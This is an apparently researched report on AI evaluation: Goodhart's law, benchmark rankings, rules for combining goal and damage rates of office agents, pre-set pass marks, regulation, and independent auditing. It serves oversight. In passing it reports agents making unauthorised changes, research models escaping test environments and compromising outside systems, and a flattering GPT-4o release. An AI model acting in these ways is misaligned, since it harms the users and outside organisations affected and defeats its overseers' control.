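In January 2018 Facebook tried to choose a better metric for its News Feed, announcing that it would give priority to "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) describes what followed, based on internal documents. To rank posts, the company gave a "like" one point,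 an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Its researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Staff for one Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

The metric made some sense, because friends who write each other long comments are probably having a more meaningful exchange than people who click and move on. But strangers who are arguing write long comments too, and publishers soon learned which posts would start arguments. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was partly causal and partly adversarial.

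The evidence is incomplete because the party's figure is its own estimate and nobody compared similar countries with and without the new ranking. Facebook denied that a change to its ranking was the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. A later adjustment by Facebook is more informative. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reports that Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

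Thomas and Uminsky conclude from cases like these that every metric is a proxy, that people will game it, that it favours the short term, and that many online metrics record what people do in surroundings designed to be addictive. In one of their examples, English hospitals in the 2000s had to see emergency patients within four hours. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen in time, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they had been. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances.

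They propose using several metrics, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving the people the system affects. This is reasonable, but Manheim warns that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing pupils in six subjects instead of two doesn't help if they cheat in every exam.

Manheim suggests several other defences. Designers can spend an afternoon trying to cheat a metric before they adopt it. They can keep its details secret, as examiners do, although people tend to work them out. They can also set a level for the system to reach instead of having it maximise the metric, which could have stopped the system partway in the example of the recommended posts.

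Manheim also suggests choosing the metric after the event. This stops people from aiming at it, but allows the favouritism that choosing in advance prevents. As a compromise, Manheim proposes publishing a set of candidate metrics beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party decide afterwards which to drop or how to weight them.

### The crash test that changed cars

Thomas and Uminsky collected failures, so their cases can't show how often metrics work. American crash tests are a good example of a metric that mostly worked.

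In 2012 IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that overlapped only the driver's-side quarter of the car's width. Such crashes bypass a car's main front structure. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles because of the test, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good".

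IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. One was rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. Some of the differences between the two sides could not be seen from outside, because manufacturers can strengthen one side with a different material or a few millimetres of extra thickness.

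Results from an older test show that the incentive mattered. The test overlaps 40 per cent of the car's width, and organisations in countries that drive on the left run it on the other side of the car. When IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model, both did well. No other organisation ran the narrower test, so nobody had given Toyota a reason to strengthen the passenger's side against it.

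IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that would help them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. It introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. In April 2018, five of the next seven small SUVs tested were rated good on that side, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). These were different models from the seven tested earlier, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison, but the change is large.

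The crash test probably worked because it closely resembles a real crash. Changes that help a car survive hitting a barrier almost always help it survive hitting a tree. Most tests of language models resemble their goal less closely, and it is often easier to pass them without meeting that goal. But AI tests can also leave things out, as the crash test left out the passenger's seat. A developer that tests for dangerous answers only in English has little incentive to check for them in Polish.

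### Do the rankings survive new questions?

In several studies, researchers wrote new questions for benchmarks that thousands of people had aimed at for years, and the rankings often held up. This suggests that Goodhart's law is less destructive than people sometimes claim.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to build a new test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each improvement on the old test set tended to come with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, the improvements on the new one would have been smaller. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying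 Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the fall in accuracy to a bias in how the new photographs were selected.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred public competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, and the organisers decided the winners on a second set that nobody had seen. The two sets of results mostly agreed.

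The record for language models is more mixed, because their training text may contain the test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that some families of models did up to 8 per cent worse on new school mathematics problems written in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both.

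These findings are good evidence against the simplest worry, that a leader on an old test has only learned the old questions. They are also consistent with how chance affects rankings. When models differ by 20 points and chance accounts for one or two, picking the highest score rarely picks the wrong model. But on a leaderboard where four rivals rank between two copies of the same model, chance can easily put the wrong model first.

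But new questions of the same kind miss the same failures as the old ones. A new exam without a penalty for wrong answers would still rank Model B above Model A. If IIHS had repeated its driver-side test on a new RAV4 of the same design, the car would have earned another good rating, and the passenger would have been no safer. Detecting these failures takes a different test, such as an exam that penalizes wrong answers or a crash test with the barrier on the passenger side.

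## How can conflicting metrics be combined, and pass marks fixed in advance?

A developer that adds tests to catch what its old ones missed will soon have conflicting results. One model finishes more of its users' tasks while another does less damage along the way, and someone has to decide which to release, if either. There are several rules for making that decision, and they can lead to different choices from the same results.

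### Four rules and three models

The figures below come from SABENCH, the 201-task test of office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. The goal rate is the share of tasks in which the agent achieved what the user wanted. The damage rate is the share in which it made at least one unauthorised change. Newer models have replaced all three models in the table, so it is meant to illustrate the rules, not to guide purchases.

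| | Goal rate | Damage rate | Goal − damage | Goal − 2 × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 83.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 80.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 80.1 | 74.6 |

The last two columns are weighted sums. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first if damage counts once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first if it counts twice. In 1,000 tasks, Pro would finish 99 fewer than Flash but do damage in 69 fewer, so Pro is the better choice of the two if a damaging task is worse than about 1.4 unfinished ones (99 ÷ 69).

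GPT-5.4 can't win under any weight on damage. It beats Flash only if the weight is above 1.51 (7.4 ÷ 4.9), and it beats Pro only if the weight is below 1.25 (2.5 ÷ 2.0). A buyer who wants a compromise between Flash and Pro will therefore never get GPT-5.4 from a weighted sum, although it loses by less than half a point when the other two are tied.

In *What are some internal and external considerations when selecting evaluation metrics?*, a guide from Singapore's national AI programme, Er recommends combining metrics into a single number because it makes models easy to compare and speeds up a team's work. The guide's example, accuracy minus 0.5 times the running time, doesn't give a unit of time, and the unit can change which model scores higher. A model that is 2 points more accurate and 3 seconds slower comes out half a point ahead if the team measures in seconds, but about 1,500 points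 behind if it measures in milliseconds.

A developer who counts only the tasks that an agent finished without damage is still choosing a weight, because this count treats emailing the wrong customer as no worse than doing nothing. Flash ranks first on this count with 85.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 81.6 and Pro with 81.1.

Er's other method is to cap one metric. The team agrees with the system's users on an acceptable level for it, then improves the other metric as much as possible within that limit. If damage must stay below 10 per cent, Flash is ruled out and GPT-5.4 wins because it has the higher goal rate of the remaining two. A cap suits harm that falls on outsiders, because an agent can't make up for exceeding the limit by finishing more tasks. However, a cap ignores differences below the limit, so an agent with 9.9 per cent damage would beat one with 1 per cent if it finished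 a single extra task.

The team also has to say whether the cap applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. GPT-5.4 did damage in 15 of the 201 tasks, a rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 11.9 per cent. Pro did damage in 11, with an interval of 3.1 to 9.5 per cent. If the whole interval has to be below 10 per cent, GPT-5.4 fails and Pro wins. Even Pro might fail if the calculation accounted for the tasks being variations on only 47 templates, which probably makes the true intervals wider.

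A third rule needs no weights or caps. It removes any model that another model matches on every metric and beats on at least one. Economists call the remaining models Pareto-optimal. Of the 11 models tested, the rule removes seven and leaves GLM-5 and the three in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, is removed because Flash had the same damage rate and a higher goal rate. The rule is a good first step because hardly anyone could object to it, but somebody still has to choose from the four. It also keeps some models that offer a poor trade-off. Compared with Flash, GLM-5 would finish 65 fewer tasks in 1,000 and do damage in only 5 fewer. The list tends to get longer as the team adds metrics, because a model that is best on just one metric can stay on it.

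Finally, a developer can require an agent to pass every test. Suppose an agent must reach at least 85 per cent of its goals, do damage in under 10 per cent of tasks, and do damage that outsiders can see in under 3 per cent. Flash fails two of these tests, and GPT-5.4 fails the third because it did visible damage in 4.0 per cent of tasks, so only Pro passes. If the developer also requires that an agent guess on no more than 10 per cent of ambiguous requests, no agent passes, because even Pro guessed on 20 per cent. That may well be the right result, whereas a weighted sum always produces a winner, even when no agent is fit for release.

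Each added veto makes it more likely that an adequate system will be rejected. If such a system has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all (0.95¹⁰). Vetoes are therefore best kept for a few serious harms.

Developers can combine several rules, using vetoes and caps for harm to other people, dropping any model that another beats on every metric, and comparing the rest with a weighted sum. With a 10 per cent cap on the measured rate, the choice here is between GPT-5.4 and Pro, and depends on whether a damaging task is worse than 1.25 unfinished tasks.

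### Writing the decision down first

Somebody who saw that table before choosing a rule could justify any of the three models with a respectable argument. The remedy is to write down the rule and everything it depends on before the test, much as the evaluation contract for driverless taxis does for operating data. For an office agent, the record might look like this:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
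| Metric | Share of tasks with at least one unauthorised change, which a program counts from the log |
| Baseline | Human assistants doing the same tasks |
| Sample size | 1,000 tasks that the developer has never used in training |
| Pass mark | Damage in no more than 80 tasks, and in fewer than the human assistants |
| Action if the agent misses it | The agent may draft emails but not send them, and the developer may retest once, on new tasks, after a fix |

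The pass mark is 80 because the developer wants to be confident that the true rate is below 10 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 10 per cent would do damage in 80 or fewer of the tasks only about 2 per cent of the time. But this strict mark would also fail an agent with a true rate of 7.5 per cent about a quarter of the time, even though that rate is acceptable. A smaller test would be much worse at distinguishing agents above 10 per cent from those below it. With 201 tasks, if any measured rate under 10 per cent counted as a pass, an agent with a true rate of 12 per cent would pass about one time in five.

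The record needs its last line because a missed pass mark is easy to explain away when a launch date is near. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that results should lead directly to decisions, such as approving a release, widening what a system may do, or withdrawing it. It also says organisations should treat their tests, thresholds and grading rules as evidence that auditors can inspect. If someone outside the company held a dated copy of the record, it would be hard to change the record unnoticed.

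A false pass happens when a system that isn't good enough meets the pass mark by luck. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent on any one metric. If the developer may choose which one of k independent metrics to count after seeing all the results, the chance of a false pass rises to 1 − 0.95ᵏ, as it did with the twenty measures of a taxi fleet.

| Metrics to choose from | Chance of a false pass |
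|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |

Three possible baselines, two ways to count damage and two sets of tasks make 12 possible comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 46 per cent. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. Retesting has a similar effect. A developer that may take a fresh test ten times and needs to pass only once has the same 40 per cent chance of a false pass, which is why the record above limits retests.

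If a system can pass on any one of several metrics, the developer can limit false passes by making each metric harder to pass. With ten metrics, a 0.5 per cent chance of a false pass on each would keep the overall chance to about 5 per cent. But good systems would also fail more often, unless the developer ran bigger tests. It is usually simpler to base the decision on one main metric, perhaps with a few others that can veto a pass, and to report the rest as information.

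### What law and policy require

The European Union has made part of this advice compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 9*), before putting such a system on the market, providers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

The article doesn't name metrics or thresholds, so a provider has to choose its own, but it does restrict how the provider can combine them. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be acceptable, so a provider can't use a good total to excuse one serious hazard. The article applies only to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that the provider could reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. Many of the side effects in this report, such as slower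 buses, probably fall outside it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting Article 9, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

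One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Until more standards exist, providers have little official help in deciding what threshold is "appropriate".

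The US Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could have significant effects on the public. Agencies must have a plan to stop using such a system if it doesn't perform at an appropriate level, and must give it up if they can't properly reduce the risk. The memo's minimum practices include testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and an agency that waives them must say so publicly.

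The memo replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, so the idea of requiring safeguards before use has survived a change of government. But the rules don't apply to national security systems or to what companies sell to customers outside the federal government.

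The White House relies on a voluntary accord for the companies that build the most advanced models. Officials met six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3, 2026 and agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team, both to check that its models are safe. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, which are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

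Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, since the auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. An auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, but the accord's dates don't guarantee it a say in them.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the US government also has an unpublished framework for judging which advanced models may be released. A campaign group requested it under freedom of information law and received 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed it only "very partly". Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could train models on them. A secret pass mark is harder to justify, because nobody outside could tell if officials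 lowered it for a favoured company.

### Who should choose the tests and run them?

A developer knows its system better than anyone. It has the internal logs, knows how earlier versions failed, and can start testing months before outsiders see the model. It also loses money if the model fails, while an outsider usually has less at stake.

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader process called assurance. Under the paper's definitions, an audit mainly examines a system's results, usually after release, and looks for violations. Assurance also examines how the organisation built the system, begins during development, and recommends improvements.

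Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, a rubric for scoring the organisation's practices and results, and a report template. They tried it on a large company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that it was usable and that it revealed problems specific to each system.

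This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers carried out both trials themselves, so we don't know how well other assessors would do. They also didn't test whether better-run projects produce better systems. And they define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could arguably include a colleague from another department.

Several AI companies have promised outsiders much closer access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. Its title rightly distinguishes access from evidence. To produce evidence, even an evaluator with a desk in the company's office and access to every system needs a question, a way to measure the answer, a pass mark, and freedom to publish a bad result.

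Without access, though, evaluators may miss the most important events. Holz writes in *Science* (*Who checks what AI can do?*) that research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and nobody outside could have discovered or verified it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late to catch such incidents. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that testing the model alone cannot assess those procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but Holz's examples support the argument.

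Companies can mean different things by "access". On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September.

Independence is just as hard to define. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in them. The check on evaluators' employment misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer pending. Evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The conditions also can't deal with an evaluator's fear that it will lose access to the next model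 if its report is harsh. This last gap may be the hardest to close, because disclosure can't remove that fear while the developer decides whom to invite.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, argues that evaluators are in effect subordinates of the developers, since they depend on them for access and have no binding standards to enforce. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues instead that policymakers are far better off with imperfect evaluations than with none, but agrees that many companies publish too little about what they tested. Both seem partly right. Even a dependent evaluator can discover something useful, but a government that wants to rely on the result should give evaluators a legal right of access, so that a developer can't punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing access.

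One party can also choose the tests and another run them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that a developer send its model to an outside auditor at least a week before release and name the tests it wants. The auditor would run them and publish the results at launch, whatever they were. This would stop the developer from hiding a bad score, but the developer could still run every test privately first and name only the ones its model passed. It would be safer for the developer to list the failures it knows about, a regulator or the people at risk to set the pass marks, and the auditor to add tests that the developer hasn't seen.

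### When a fixed metric goes stale

One objection to fixing metrics in advance is that AI changes faster than the metrics. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop that many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to agents, which act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. For example, a pass mark written for a chatbot in 2024 might not cover an agent deleting files. A fixed metric also gives developers a fixed target, and by Goodhart's law a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

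This is a strong argument against permanent metrics, but a metric has to stay fixed only while someone uses it to judge a particular system. Three practices make it easier to keep a metric fixed for that long.

One approach is to revise metrics on dates set in advance. Each version gets a number, and a new version applies to the next system, not the one under test. The one exception should be that testers who discover a new danger partway through can add a test for it, but nobody should be able to drop a test or lower a pass mark at that stage. Running the old and new versions once on the same systems also helps show how much of a change in scores comes from the test. Article 9 of the EU AI Act allows such revisions, since it requires providers to review and update their risk management regularly for as long as the system is in use.

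The second practice is to keep some test questions secret. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 similar questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. A model then scores 92 per cent on the published questions and 84 per cent on the secret ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so the developer has probably trained the model on the published questions, deliberately or not. The evaluator therefore compares the 84 per cent score with the pass mark.

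When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can read the secret test questions, which then don't stay secret for long. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need protection for their models, and that without it the evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust. Until better methods exist, the evaluator can have the developer agree by contract not to keep or study the questions, and can replace them after each use. Writing new questions is expensive, so evaluators have a reason to share the cost.

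The third practice is to keep measuring after release, with the power to reverse the decision. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law, including the rules on government purchasing, already authorizes agencies to keep evaluating systems in this way. An agency buying a system could require a repeat test in the contract.

A developer also needs to decide beforehand what would make it reverse a release decision. Suppose it releases an office agent because tests put its damage rate at 5.5 per cent. Before release, it agrees to check a random sample of 400 real tasks from the first month, and to withdraw the agent's permission to send emails if it finds damage in more than 32 of them. This would happen only 1 or 2 per cent of the time if the true rate was 5.5 per cent, but about 99 per cent of the time if it was 12 per cent. The same sample would also show whether SABENCH-style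 tasks resemble what people ask for.

A developer should set a stricter pass mark and test more before a release it can't reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But once it publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), it can't get the copies back, and bad results found later can only change its decisions about the next model.
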